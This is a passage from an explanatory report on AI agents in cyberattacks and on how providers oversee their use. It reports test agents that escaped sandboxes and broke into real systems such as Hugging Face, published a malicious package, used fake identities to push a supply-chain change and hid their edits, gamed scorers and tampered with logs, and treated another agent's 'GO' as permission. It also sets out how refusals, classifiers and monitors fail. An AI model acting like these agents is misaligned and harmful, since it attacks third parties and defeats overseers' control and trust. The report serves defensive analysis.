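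The finding also comes mostly from detected attacks. Quieter agents would be less likely to appear in Google's data, so noisy ones may look more typical than they are. The trade-off can change too. ARTEX does not hide its behaviour by default, but operators can already change its network addresses and some other identifying marks, and could presumably slow it down. Google expects stealth to improve, and the British agency warns that it may.

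In Irregular's tests, GPT-6 Astra was hardly better at evasion than its predecessor, which gives some reason to think that evasion won't improve automatically as models do. For now, a human operator can make up for some of this weakness, as Vapor Panda's did by directing the agents to look for machines without CrowdStrike's software.

The table shows who or what did most of the work at each stage. "Unclear" means the public evidence does not settle the question.

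| Case | Choosing targets | Breaking in | Exploring and spreading | Taking data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberStrikeAI against educational institutions | People | People, by hand | Agent | Agent |
| GTG-1002 | People | Mostly the agent | Mostly the agent | Mostly the agent, by Anthropic's account |
| South Korean banks (ARTEX) | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Data on about 67,000 people stolen; agents' share unclear |
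| ConnectWise customers (ARTEX) | Unclear | Stolen credential, with automated sign-ins | Automated; agents' share unclear | No confirmed theft |
| Vapor Panda (ARTEX) | People | Agents, sometimes with keys from the operator | Agents, with human instructions | Agents read mailboxes in at least one case |
| Credential theft, second quarter of 2026 | Agents, by scanning for an aim the attacker set | Attacker at the first organisation, agents elsewhere | Unclear | Agents |
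| exploit_agent | Probably a person | Agents, from published fix to launched exploit | Unclear | Stolen data on the server, with no shown link to the exploits |

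## What happens when nobody asked the system to attack?

Somebody wanted each of the intrusions described so far, but functional risk can arise without anyone wanting an attack. An agent can attack a third party because doing so looks like a way to finish its assigned task, and whoever assigned the task may find out weeks later or not at all. Models that only produce text don't pose this risk directly, because a person must still act on what they write.

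The best-documented cases occurred in 2026, during tests of hacking skill. The evaluators had asked the agents to attack something, but not the companies and people that the agents reached. The cases are therefore weaker evidence about agents that book travel or tidy spreadsheets, whose tasks give them much less reason to break into anything.

### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how in July AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, the set of 898 exploit tasks. Each agent had to exploit a given piece of software and retrieve a hidden string, the "flag". The agent was meant to work alone in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer, without internet access. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never intended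 to release, comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol.

The agents got around their isolation, reached the internet and left messages for one another on an improvised message board. Some then searched other companies' systems for ExploitGym solutions. One took over a customer's application on the cloud platform Modal, in case an earlier test run had left the answer there, but found nothing useful. From 11 July, agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, gained administrator-level access in several of its clusters and took a limited amount of private data. Agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol copied some private evaluation data into a public dataset. Others gained control of one of OpenAI's own research clusters. OpenAI says the events did not affect its customers' data.

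Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible. An alert at OpenAI on 19 July led to an investigation, which connected the two events the next day. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, reports that OpenAI learned of its responsibility when it asked to have some credentials revoked and was told they already had been.

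OpenAI could have found out much earlier. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent using the message board and reaching the internet. On 4 July, heavy agent traffic knocked out an internal service. OpenAI repaired it and resumed the tests, but the people who led the repair did not know about the message board. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several such signs.

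OpenAI let two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spend a total of six days at the company examining the agents' behaviour, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and 700 took part in the attack, according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*. About 500 agents therefore used the board without joining in. OpenAI quotes a few that declined because the attack was "clearly unethical", but others may simply have had nothing to contribute. noze also reports that 7% of the transcripts METR examined were spoofed, so the record of what the agents did isn't wholly reliable.

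### Tests that were connected to the internet by mistake

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that a review of 141,006 test runs found six in which Claude had broken into real systems at three organisations. All six used environments from Irregular, the security company that also tested GPT-6 Astra. The agents had to find a flag in a fictional network. Their instructions said that everything was simulated and that they had no internet access, but the connection was live because Anthropic and Irregular had misunderstood each other.

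| Model | What it reached | Damage | What it did when the target looked real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 (four runs) | A company whose web domain matched the name of the fictional target | It took credentials and got into a database holding several hundred rows of real data | Noted in its reasoning in all four runs that the company was real, and carried on |
| Mythos 5 (one run) | PyPI, a public registry of software packages, where it published a malicious package | The package ran on 15 systems in about an hour; credentials from one, at a security company, gave access to more of that company's systems | Reasoned that publishing would be wrong on the real internet, then concluded that this internet was simulated |
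| Internal research model (one run) | One company's web application, after a scan of about 9,000 targets | It compromised the application | Concluded that the target was real, and stopped |

Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, but this ratio is weak evidence of how readily Claude attacks outsiders, because many of the other runs may have had no open connection, or no real system that an agent could mistake for its target.

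The earliest of these incidents happened in April, and Anthropic found them in late July. The two organisations it had managed to contact by then had not noticed anything. If OpenAI's agents had not attacked a company that was watching its systems, the Claude incidents might still be unknown. We should therefore treat the public list of such cases as a minimum.

A similar accident happened with OpenAI's models in Irregular's tests. In a notice of 4 August, OpenAI (2026) says the name of a fictional target happened to match a real domain, and a misconfiguration had again left the test connected to the internet. The model exploited a basic flaw in the real website, then found and used credentials for operating it. Irregular identified no impact beyond that site's own data. Irregular had also told OpenAI about related incidents in the same environment involving other AI developers, whom OpenAI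 does not name.

Much less is public about a case in Australia. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that in September the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, confirmed that an OpenAI agent had broken into the statistics portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance. The agent accessed public and non-public files. The article doesn't say what the agent's task was or what the non-public files contained, so the case does little to explain why such attacks happen.

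### How often do agents exceed their task?

After an incident of its own, AISI published an *Incident Report* covering 122 test runs of seven models on two cyber ranges between 25 and 28 July. The agents had to break into three connected simulated environments and retrieve a flag. AISI had given them internet access so that they could download tools, and had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber activity. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations.

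In the most serious case, an agent running Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack, in which an attacker tampers with software that other people will install. It proposed a malicious change to a real open-source project and created fake identities to press the maintainer to accept it. When someone publicly challenged the proposal, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused the change, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. AISI discovered the activity on 28 July, when its security team saw unusual data leaving a test system, and stopped the runs within an hour.

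Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, and a single run of GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. These actions occurred in nine of the 43 Mythos 5 runs (21%), one of the 35 Sol runs (3%), and none of the remaining 44. The 21% probably overestimates how often Mythos 5 would do this independently, because one agent left accounts and instructions on a public site that later agents found and used. Without the first agent's activity, several of the others might have stayed within bounds. Sol's run also reused a credential that another developer's agent had left exposed.

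AISI later ran a version of the experiment in a simulation, where no live systems were at risk. Help Net Security reports that GPT-6 Astra completed a supply-chain attack on out-of-scope targets in 29.2% of its runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3%, and GPT-5.5 in none. As in July, the attacks involved fake identities, and some of the fake accounts argued against accurate security reviews.

These results seem to conflict with OpenAI's own. OpenAI describes Astra as better than Sol at staying within its authorised scope, and Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* quotes the company's figures, in which Sol went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time and Astra 0%. AISI counted completed attacks, which may partly explain the difference, because a model that is better at hacking will complete more attacks even if it starts no more of them. But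 AISI also found that Astra engaged in unsanctioned attack activities in general at a higher rate than the older models, so skill is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

It is more likely that a model could learn to stay in scope in the kinds of situation its developer tests but still go out of scope in others. AISI acknowledges a similar problem with its own method. It finds information from past incidents useful for testing new models, but says evaluators also need to spot failures that no earlier model has shown.

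The simulation's main weakness, according to AISI, is that Astra may have noticed that its surroundings were artificial. A model that notices this might attack more freely because nobody could get hurt, or behave better because someone is probably watching. The 29.2% could therefore be too high or too low as an estimate of what Astra would do on the real internet. AISI says only that Astra might attempt such an attack there.

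### What it means that the safeguards were off

The evaluators ran these tests without at least some of the safeguards that protect public products. OpenAI did not run its production safety classifiers or its monitoring of the agents' reasoning on the tests that led to the Hugging Face attack. Anthropic's models ran without the usual classifiers and monitoring, and AISI disabled the cyber classifiers in July and in the simulation.

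The rates above are therefore not estimates for the ordinary products. OpenAI found that a model's tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym tasks can fall more than a hundredfold when it runs with ChatGPT's usual software and instructions. This reduction matters less when many agents run at once. For example, if one agent in ten would attack without these measures and one in a thousand with them, we should still expect about one attack among 1,200 agents even with the measures. In July, a single agent's discovery often helped the rest.

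OpenAI also says that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible, but it is a flattering comparison because OpenAI had improved its detection of these behaviours with hindsight.

The results are still relevant even though the safeguards were missing. Developers and evaluators have to run powerful models without them before release, so they are the people most likely to cause such an accident. Safety training alone also did not keep the Claude models within bounds. OpenAI expects many other models to reach comparable capabilities soon, including open ones, whose users can remove the safeguards.

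### Was the test at fault?

Anthropic describes its incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment, which is how well a model's conduct matches its developers' intentions. The strongest evidence for this is the false statement in the instructions. An agent that is allowed to attack everything it can reach, and is told that all of it is simulated, will treat a real company as part of the exercise. The OpenAI model made a similar mistake in Irregular's tests, which also suggests that the environment was the cause, since the two developers train their models separately.

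But a faulty test explains how the agents reached real systems better than it explains what they did there. In all four runs, Opus 4.7 continued after its reasoning had identified the company as real. In two of them, it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise. Mythos 5 went to great lengths to publish its package, and even tried to get money for a phone number it needed to register an account. Anthropic says this fell short of ideal behaviour whatever the model believed. Anthropic's internal research model stopped in similar circumstances, so continuing wasn't the only possible response. That comparison rests on one run, though, and this newer model had unusually clear evidence that its target was unrelated to the exercise.

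The AISI incident also had a fault in its set-up. In some runs, misconfigured instructions made it seem to the agent that it could solve the task only by going beyond its scope. But in other runs, agents behaved the same way even though they had everything they needed for the intended solution. Better isolation would have helped at Hugging Face, but OpenAI had tested the sandbox, and the agents got out by exploiting flaws that nobody knew about.

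### Were the agents after a higher score?

Developers train agents partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever behaviour earned a high score, even if that behaviour was a shortcut. Researchers call this reward hacking, and OpenAI names it as a primary driver of the Hugging Face attack.

The agents' behaviour after they found the answers is the best evidence for this explanation. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that within four hours agents developed a cheat that worked on any ExploitGym task. They then spent days trying to make the scorer accept cheated answers, and tried to tamper with logs. OpenAI explains that some agents had read the published description of ExploitGym, in which the scorer checks whether the agent used the intended flaw. OpenAI's version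 made no such check, so the agents already had the flags they needed and the attack on Hugging Face could not have raised their scores.

The agent's attempt to fool the scorer makes sense only if its behaviour follows the score, or what it takes the score to be. An agent pursuing only the flag would have stopped after four hours, and one trying to do the assigned work would have gone back to the intended flaw.

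The tasks that caused trouble also fit this explanation. Before the incident, none of OpenAI's models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. This means an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as a solved one. The agents seldom gave up, and some took greater risks the longer they worked.

OpenAI found the same tendency in training, where attempts to find hidden files and probe the test software had become more common in a run that contributed to the research model. In one case, an agent asked to recreate a software package exploited a previously unknown flaw in its testing interface, copied the original and received a high reward. The exploit never reached a third party, but it shows that an agent given an ordinary programming task can turn to hacking without being told to attack anything.

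According to Fortune (2026), Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, said that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and behaved somewhat cautiously. We would expect this from score-seeking, which doesn't require hostility towards the victim. Hugging Face's staff had to deal with the same intrusion whatever the agent's motive.

Score-seeking does not explain why some agents stopped working on their own tasks and collected access and credentials that might be useful to the group. OpenAI thinks the unauthorised communication began because the models had learned to cooperate in multi-agent training and kept doing so in tests where they were meant to work alone. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that the company concluded the breach was as much a failure of alignment as of security.

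The rule-breaking that AISI found in its cyber evaluations is suggestive but less direct evidence. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports that the models, when questioned afterwards, often failed to admit to cheating and described it as wrong less than half the time. But an agent that cheats to complete a task usually acts the same way as one that cheats for a score. The Hugging Face case is unusual because the two would have acted differently.

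### Were the limits unclear?

An agent can also exceed its authority because nobody told it where its authority ended. Anthropic's instructions set no limits on where Claude could look for the flag, and the company thinks a clear list of permitted systems would probably have kept Claude off the internet. AISI's instructions in July listed the networks the agents could attack and named several systems as out of bounds, but did not explain how the agents could use the open internet. AISI had not thought it necessary to tell a model with safety training to leave third parties alone.

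AISI's simulation tests this explanation most directly, because AISI also tried stricter instructions that limited the agent to a list of local systems. Astra still occasionally completed attacks on simulated internet targets. "Occasionally" suggests that the clearer wording helped, but Help Net Security gives no rate, so we can't tell how much.

Astra also often asked for permission before it attacked, which neither older model ever did. It received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement, and sometimes took this as approval even when it noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. Something similar happened at Hugging Face. OpenAI quotes an agent that reasoned that the task did not cover external systems and that it should not harm real infrastructure. The agent paused, another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated the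 message as authorisation and went ahead.

This agent understood the limit well enough but was wrong about who could lift it. Neither another agent nor OpenAI could authorise an attack on Hugging Face's servers, because that permission has to come from their owner. Clearer instructions could have corrected the mistake only if they specified whose permission counts, and the agent would still have had to follow them after days of failed attempts.

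Instructions are likely to be even vaguer outside tests. Someone who asks an agent to finish a report by Friday will not usually list the systems it must leave alone, and may be asleep when the agent asks for permission.

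## How far can the companies that run the models oversee their use?

A company that runs a model on its own servers (the provider) can see much of any attack that uses the model. An agent sends every result back to the model, so the provider can read both what the agent tried and what happened. With a chat assistant, the provider sees only what the person chose to type.

The companies' oversight has gaps, though. The PaperCut attacker ran OpenAI's agent framework with a DeepSeek model, so OpenAI's models received no requests to refuse. Help Net Security describes an espionage group, which Google links to China, that used Claude, Gemini or Codex to write exploits and fraudulent emails, so each company would have seen only its share of the work. Providers also can't see whether the target's owner has agreed to the attack.

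### Refusals

Models learn to refuse during post-training, from examples of good answers and from ratings by people or another AI system. According to the Frontier Model Forum, some developers also train models to give the harmless part of an answer, such as how to defend against an attack, and leave out the rest.

The great advantage of refusal for written answers is that it comes before the user has received anything, though it suits actions less well, as section 1 explained. But the model can base its decision only on the conversation. The Forum also warns that training a model to refuse changes its surface behaviour and leaves the underlying capability in place, so anyone who gets past the refusal can use the model's full capability.

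Daybreak is OpenAI's programme for security workers. Its Blue tier removes the filters around the general models, and its Red tier adds models trained specifically for security work. In *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026), published on 10 August, OpenAI counted how often each model completed requests for advanced work, such as combining several exploits or getting past a login.

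| Model and access | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ordinary safeguards | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

Removing the filters made almost no difference for these requests because the model still refused them. This is decent evidence that refusal training works when somebody openly asks for something dangerous, but weaker evidence that it works against attackers who hide their purpose or persist after a refusal.

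In the same test, the 95% counts as an improvement because OpenAI built GPT-5.6-Cyber to help defenders. One sample request is for a program that reads protected browser data on a Mac without the usual prompt. A thief could ask for it in the same words as a tester checking a company's laptops.

### Classifiers

A classifier reads requests or answers separately from the model, so it can block an exchange even after the model has agreed to help. The Forum describes several kinds. One is a general language model with suitable instructions, which is easy to set up but slow and expensive at high volume. Another is a model trained for the job, which is cheaper to run. A third, called a probe, reads the main model's internal activity and can stop an answer before it is complete, but it usually needs retraining for each new version of the main model.

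Anthropic introduced real-time cyber classifiers with Opus 4.7 on 16 April 2026, according to the newsletter AppSec Santa (2026). Anthropic later said that the classifiers on Claude Fable 5 sort requests into four groups. Two of these groups are "dual use", meaning that the capability is useful to both defenders and attackers.

| Group | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, other malware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
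| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits, lateral movement | Block until Anthropic can better limit access to known good users |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools can already find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction |
| Benign use | Fixing code, reading logs, taking malware apart to study it | Allow, with some mistaken blocks |

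Anthropic accepts that it will block some harmless requests. It sets the threshold so that only requests that look very clearly safe get through, and it calls the harmless requests it blocks the "safety margin". It made this margin wider for Fable 5 than for earlier models.

Anthropic also bases what it blocks on what other companies' models can do. It tries to stop Fable 5 from finding software flaws that other widely available models cannot find, and to allow the rest. Its draft scale for rating jailbreaks (inputs that get a model past its safeguards) works similarly. A jailbreak that let a model find the Log4Shell flaw would have been serious in December 2021 but scores zero now, because every scanner detects that flaw. This is a sensible way to measure uplift, but it lets the least careful developer of a capable model loosen the limits at other companies.

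Much of the burden of these restrictions falls on defenders. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many faced high refusal rates across frontier models. When AppSec Santa's author was studying a worm that targets Claude Code, Claude Code refused to discuss it. Anthropic classes that kind of work as benign in its list for Fable 5, yet its help page still warned in October that the classifiers may interrupt malware analysis. If a hospital's security team is allowed to use only one model, it can't switch to another after a refusal the way a criminal can.

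### Why single steps prove little

A penetration tester's commands can be identical to a criminal's, so a classifier that checks only a single step has little evidence for telling the two apart. Anthropic says the legitimate case differs from the harmful one in "who is doing the work, and under what authorization".

Feng, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *AgentHazard*, tested whether agents notice harm that builds up over several steps. Each of their 2,653 cases has a harmful goal and a series of steps, about twelve on average, that look legitimate individually. In Claude Code, the share of cases with harmful behavior ranged from 20.4% with the model Qwen2.5-72B to 82.9% with GLM-4.6. The share also varied by framework. Kimi-K2 behaved harmfully in 24.6% of cases in Claude Code and 71.1% in OpenClaw, an open-source framework, although some other models behaved harmfully more often in Claude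 Code.

Most of the models were open, so the rates may not apply to the leading closed models. Some of the lower rates could also reflect limited skill rather than caution. The study used an AI model to judge harm and gave it the harmful goal. A provider's monitor would have to infer the goal, which makes its task harder than the judge's.

Reading the whole session helps distinguish an intrusion from a student's question about scanning. It helps less with a penetration test, which can follow the same sequence of steps as a crime. A long record sometimes also contains evidence about permission, since no honest tester would have all 395 of the PaperCut agents' victims as clients. An attack on a single hospital provides much less evidence of this kind.

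### Ten thousand false alarms

Monitoring is also difficult because attacks are rare. In an invented example, a provider handles 1,000,000 sessions, of which 100 are malicious. Its monitor catches 95% of the malicious sessions and wrongly flags 1% of the others. It therefore raises 95 true alarms and 9,999 false ones, so under 1% of its alarms are correct. A reviewer who spent ten minutes on each alarm would need about 1,700 hours to check them all.

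If a share π of sessions is malicious, and the monitor flags a share s of those and a share f of the rest, then the share of alarms that are right is πs / (πs + (1 − π)f). The odds that a session is malicious start at 1 to 9,999, and each independent check that flags it multiplies them by s/f, which is 95 here. After one check flags the session, the odds are about 1 to 105. If a second check with the same s and f also flags it, they rise to about 9 to 10. The second check leaves about 90 true alarms and 100 false ones, so about 47% of the remaining alarms are right. However, the two checks together miss about ten attacks, while one check alone misses about five.

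This depends heavily on the two monitors being independent, meaning that the second is no more likely to flag a harmless session if the first has flagged it. The table holds true alarms at 90 and varies how many of the first monitor's false alarms the second repeats.

| Mistakes repeated by the second check | False alarms left | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 1% (independent) | 100 | 47% |
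| 10% | 1,000 | 8% |
| 30% | 3,000 | 3% |
| 100% | 9,999 | 0.9% |

Two monitors that read the same session are unlikely to be independent, even if they come from different companies. An authorised penetration test will look like an attack to both, because neither has access to the contract. A check that uses different information, such as who the customer is, who owns the target, or whether a victim has complained, should be more independent. Providers can also measure how often their safeguards fail together. The Frontier Model Forum recommends this kind of combined testing as well as tests of single safeguards, because a combination can have weaknesses that don't appear when each safeguard is tested alone.

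Reviewing accounts instead of sessions could solve the problem if false alarms fell at random. Suppose the million sessions come from 50,000 accounts with 20 sessions each, and five of the accounts belong to attackers. The provider reviews every account with at least five flagged sessions. With random false alarms, an honest account would almost never reach five, so the review would find the attackers and nobody else.

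But some users will trigger far more false alarms than others. Suppose nearly all of the false alarms come from 500 security testers, whose every session looks like an attack. The provider then has to review 505 accounts to find five attackers, so again only about 1% of the accounts it reviews belong to attackers. If it can verify 450 of the testers and exclude them from review, 55 accounts remain, and 9% of those belong to attackers. Identity checks therefore make monitoring more useful, as long as none of the 450 verified accounts belongs to an attacker.

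How many false alarms a provider can tolerate depends on how it responds to an alarm. A wrongly blocked request is a nuisance, and a classifier can be worth having even if most of its blocks are mistakes. Closing a customer's account or reporting the customer to the police requires much better evidence.

### Google's account closures

Account review looks for patterns over time. The Forum's example is a user who asks many questions within an hour about increasingly specific exploit techniques, where no single question would set off a filter.

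Google regularly reports what it finds this way. It disabled assets belonging to two groups, according to ITPro's *Google says hacker groups are using Gemini to augment attacks*, from February 2026. One had compiled information on people in Pakistan, and the other had looked for email addresses and account details linked to targets in Ukraine and the defence sector. In September, Google reported that a Chinese-linked espionage group had used Gemini to design an automated framework for penetration testing. The activity had not gone beyond attempts to build the framework, and Google disabled the group's assets. Account review can therefore let a provider act on a suspicious project before there is a victim.

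Google also uses what it learns from these cases to improve its classifiers and models. The effect of the closures themselves is harder to judge without knowing how many of the banned groups soon returned under other names. Google's May 2026 report describes attackers who register accounts in bulk and pool them, so losing one may barely hinder them. Pooling also weakens the account rule in the example above, which assumes that an attacker's sessions stay in one account. Google says providers can look for signs of pooling in network data.

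### Verified access for defenders

OpenAI and Anthropic both respond to the complaint that safeguards block defenders by verifying users' identities and then relaxing the safeguards for them. CyberScoop reported that OpenAI launched Daybreak in May 2026 with three levels of access, and the company added the Blue and Red tiers in August. OpenAI relies on identity checks, monitoring, account security, restrictions on use and signed legal statements.

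The rules have since become stricter for some newer models. Blue was enough for reduced refusals on GPT-5.6 Sol and still is on GPT-6 Sol. By late November, OpenAI required Red for GPT-6.2 Sol and GPT-6.2 Astra, and individuals cannot apply for Red. GPT-6 Cyber needs a separate approval, and its API accepts requests only from approved network addresses. Reduced refusals also stay off until an approved user switches them on, which limits the harm from careless use of an approved account.

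On 6 October 2026, Anthropic replaced its single level of verified access with three. According to Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, individuals can apply only for Defense Access. Organisations can also apply for Red Team Access or for Specialized Access, which involves an in-depth review in collaboration with the US government. Anthropic considers whether someone could divert the access or compel an organisation to hand it over, and it is more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. It aims to answer within seven business days. In *I’m Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, Helton, a security practitioner who was blocked by an earlier version of these safeguards, says approval took a few days. That is quick enough for a research project, but too long to help someone dealing with an intrusion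 that started the same day.

Verification establishes who the customer is, but not whether the customer may attack a particular machine. OpenAI's rules allow work only on systems that users own or have explicit permission to test, and make users responsible for staying within that limit. Anthropic's default is narrower, allowing verified organisations to work on their own code, products and infrastructure but requiring separate approval to use the model on behalf of their clients. Anthropic therefore doesn't have to trust an organisation's claim that somebody else has consented, but a penetration-testing firm needs extra permission for its ordinary business.

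A provider could check targets as well as people. Companies that issue security certificates for websites already ask applicants to prove that they control the domain, and an AI provider could ask for the same proof from a tester or the tester's client. It could then compare the agent's commands with the list of approved targets. This check would work better for websites than for the internal networks behind them, where machine names and addresses mean little to an outsider.

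The Frontier Model Forum says vetting can fail because people can fabricate credentials or change employers, legitimate organisations can have dishonest staff, and manual checks are hard to scale. Small organisations may also lack the staff to meet the requirements. Mboizi (2026), in *OpenAI Commits $1B to Put Daybreak AI in Defenders’ Hands*, reports that in September OpenAI promised $1 billion in subsidised access, training and support over six months. The subsidy should make access more affordable, but small organisations still have to pass the checks.

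OpenAI also lets security companies build its cyber models into their own products and services (OpenAI, *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands*, 2026). This helps more defenders, including those who would never apply for access themselves. But because another company is between OpenAI and the user, OpenAI depends partly on that company to notice misuse. Anthropic accepts applications from firms whose own staff use Claude and deliver only finished work, such as a report, but in October it had not yet opened applications for products that customers operate themselves.

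### Who reads the sessions?

To review past sessions, a provider has to store them, and its staff sometimes have to read them. This is awkward for security work, because a session may contain a flaw that nobody has fixed yet or personal data from a company that has just been breached. Attackers would also have reason to steal the stored sessions.

Some organisations therefore have zero data retention agreements, under which the provider does not keep their data. In April 2026, Anthropic's application form, *Cyber Use Case*, said these organisations could not join the verification programme. By October, the programme admitted organisations that already had a retention exemption for Anthropic's most capable models, but it still required retention by default so that Anthropic could watch for misuse. The company also plans to let eligible customers keep the data in cloud storage they control.

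Human review of automatic flags is another default requirement. Amazon's cloud service Bedrock doesn't support it yet, so Anthropic offers verified access there only to the exempt organisations. I think this is a reasonable compromise, but it means the customers with the most permissive access can include those whose past sessions Anthropic is least able to inspect. A mistake in the original vetting therefore matters more.

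OpenAI also treats zero retention as separate from Daybreak approval. A project with zero retention must set up an additional arrangement, Private Safety Processing, before it can use GPT-6 Cyber.

### Stolen access

Identity checks establish who owns an account, so they help little when somebody else is using it. Mandiant responded to several cases of "LLMjacking" in 2026, in which intruders broke into an organisation's cloud systems and used its access to AI models. Help Net Security reports that the fraudulent charges passed $100,000 in a day in some cases and reached $1 million in the worst. In another case, a network of hijacked computers made millions of requests with leaked credentials in about 24 hours before somebody revoked them.

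In an intrusion described by SecurityBrief US, an attacker entered a victim's cloud environment, switched on AI services and requested a larger allowance of graphics hardware. To the provider, this would have looked like an existing business customer expanding its use of AI. One theft can also provide the means for another, as in the ARTEX operation that Amazon's decoy systems recorded.

Stolen access to models is also sold in underground shops, where Google found prices from $0.10 to $25 per million tokens. At those prices, the roughly 1.4 billion tokens that Vapor Panda's planning agents read in a single intrusion would cost between $140 and $35,000. The supply seems ample, since Google found one exposed server that held more than 23,800 stolen secrets, including keys for AI services.

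Stolen access undermines each of the checks described so far, because the account belongs to a customer with a real name, a payment history and perhaps years of harmless sessions. Verified accounts are worth more to a thief than ordinary ones. In the example with 50,000 accounts, an attacker who takes over one of the 450 verified accounts drops off the review list and gets a model that refuses less.

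Providers can make logins and keys harder to steal. OpenAI has required hardware security keys for individual Daybreak accounts since 1 September 2026. Anthropic gave organisations with Defense Access until 15 December to adopt phishing-resistant logins and stop using API keys, the long passwords that programs use to reach a model. Until then, those keys expire every seven days, so a stolen key works for a week at most, though an AI agent can do a lot in that time.

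Lists of approved network addresses stop someone who uses a copied key from elsewhere, but not an intruder who works from inside the approved organisation. In the credential theft of the second quarter of 2026, for instance, the attacker sent traffic from the first victim's cloud systems, so it came from legitimate addresses.

A sudden change in behaviour may be the best remaining clue. If a company that has never used AI services spends $100,000 on them in a day, the provider can easily notice without using a language model. A thief who keeps to the customer's usual volume would be much harder to spot, and would probably not appear in Mandiant's list of expensive cases.

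### Can a person approve what an agent does?

Limits on the agent itself, such as least privilege, don't require the provider to guess who is a criminal. OpenAI advises Daybreak customers to run agents in isolated environments, specify which systems and actions are authorised, and enforce those limits with permission settings. It also urges them to switch Codex from full access to "auto-review". Before an action that needs extra permissions runs, auto-review evaluates it and can block it if it carries a significant risk of destruction.

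These measures suit the accidents in section 5, where the people in charge didn't want an attack. They do little against attackers, who can build their own frameworks without them. Human approval doesn't help either when the attacker is the one approving, as in GTG-1002.

For an honest customer, the difficulty is speed. CrowdStrike's figure for ARTEX is more than 1,500 commands an hour, or at least one every 2.4 seconds. Someone who takes 30 seconds to consider each command can check 120 an hour, or 8% of them. Checking them all would take about a dozen people, who would soon start approving commands without reading them.

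The customer could instead slow the agent down to 120 commands an hour, which is still three times the pace of a busy human intruder by CrowdStrike's count. This is practical in a planned penetration test, where a two-day delay rarely matters. It is less practical for a defensive agent during an attack, because a defender with only minutes to save a network, like the school in the PaperCut campaign, can't spend half a minute on each countermeasure.

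A better arrangement is for a person to decide in advance which machines the agent may touch, what it may do there and for how long, and for software to enforce those limits. The agent then needs further approval only before it exceeds them, uses a password it has just found, or does something nobody can undo. If a hypothetical 2% of 1,500 hourly commands needed approval, the approver would get 30 requests and need about 15 minutes each hour to consider them. The arrangement works only if the software can recognise which commands need approval.

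The approval also has to come through a channel that agents cannot write to, or an agent may again take another agent's "GO" as permission. Logs need the same protection. They can't stop a command that takes effect in two seconds, but if they are intact, the owner of the damaged server can use them to find out what happened.

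## What can laws and release decisions control?

A provider's safeguards cover only the requests that reach its servers, and the provider decides how strict they are. Governments can bind providers and everyone else, but they have to choose what to regulate. In the case of the flawed file-exchange program from section 1, a law could forbid people to publish an explanation of the flaw, supply an exploit for it, release a model that can write the exploit, give certain customers access to the model, or break into a server. A ban on explanations can apply before an attack but also restricts administrators, students and journalists, while a ban on break-ins restricts only intruders but the police usually enforce it after the damage.

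### Is an exploit speech or a tool?

The US First Amendment limits how far the government can restrict text. It doesn't bind private companies, so OpenAI can train a model to refuse explanations that Congress would struggle to ban. Exploit code is harder to classify because people can read it and computers can run it.

A useful precedent is *Universal City Studios, Inc. v. Corley*, decided in 2001 by the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court in New York. The case concerned DeCSS, a program that removes the encryption from DVDs so that people can copy the films. Jon Johansen, a Norwegian teenager, wrote it in 1999, apparently because he wanted to play DVDs on Linux. Eric Corley, who published a magazine for hackers, put the program on his website with an article about it and linked to other sites that offered it. Eight film studios sued him under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998,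 which bans supplying technology designed primarily to get past the technical locks on copyrighted works. The trial judge ordered Corley to stop posting the program or knowingly linking to it, and the appeals court upheld the order.

Corley argued that code instructs a computer as a recipe instructs a cook. The judges agreed that code can be speech, since programmers learn from reading it. But a person must understand a recipe and decide to act on it before it produces anything, whereas a program can take effect after a single click. The judges concluded that code combines expressive and functional elements.

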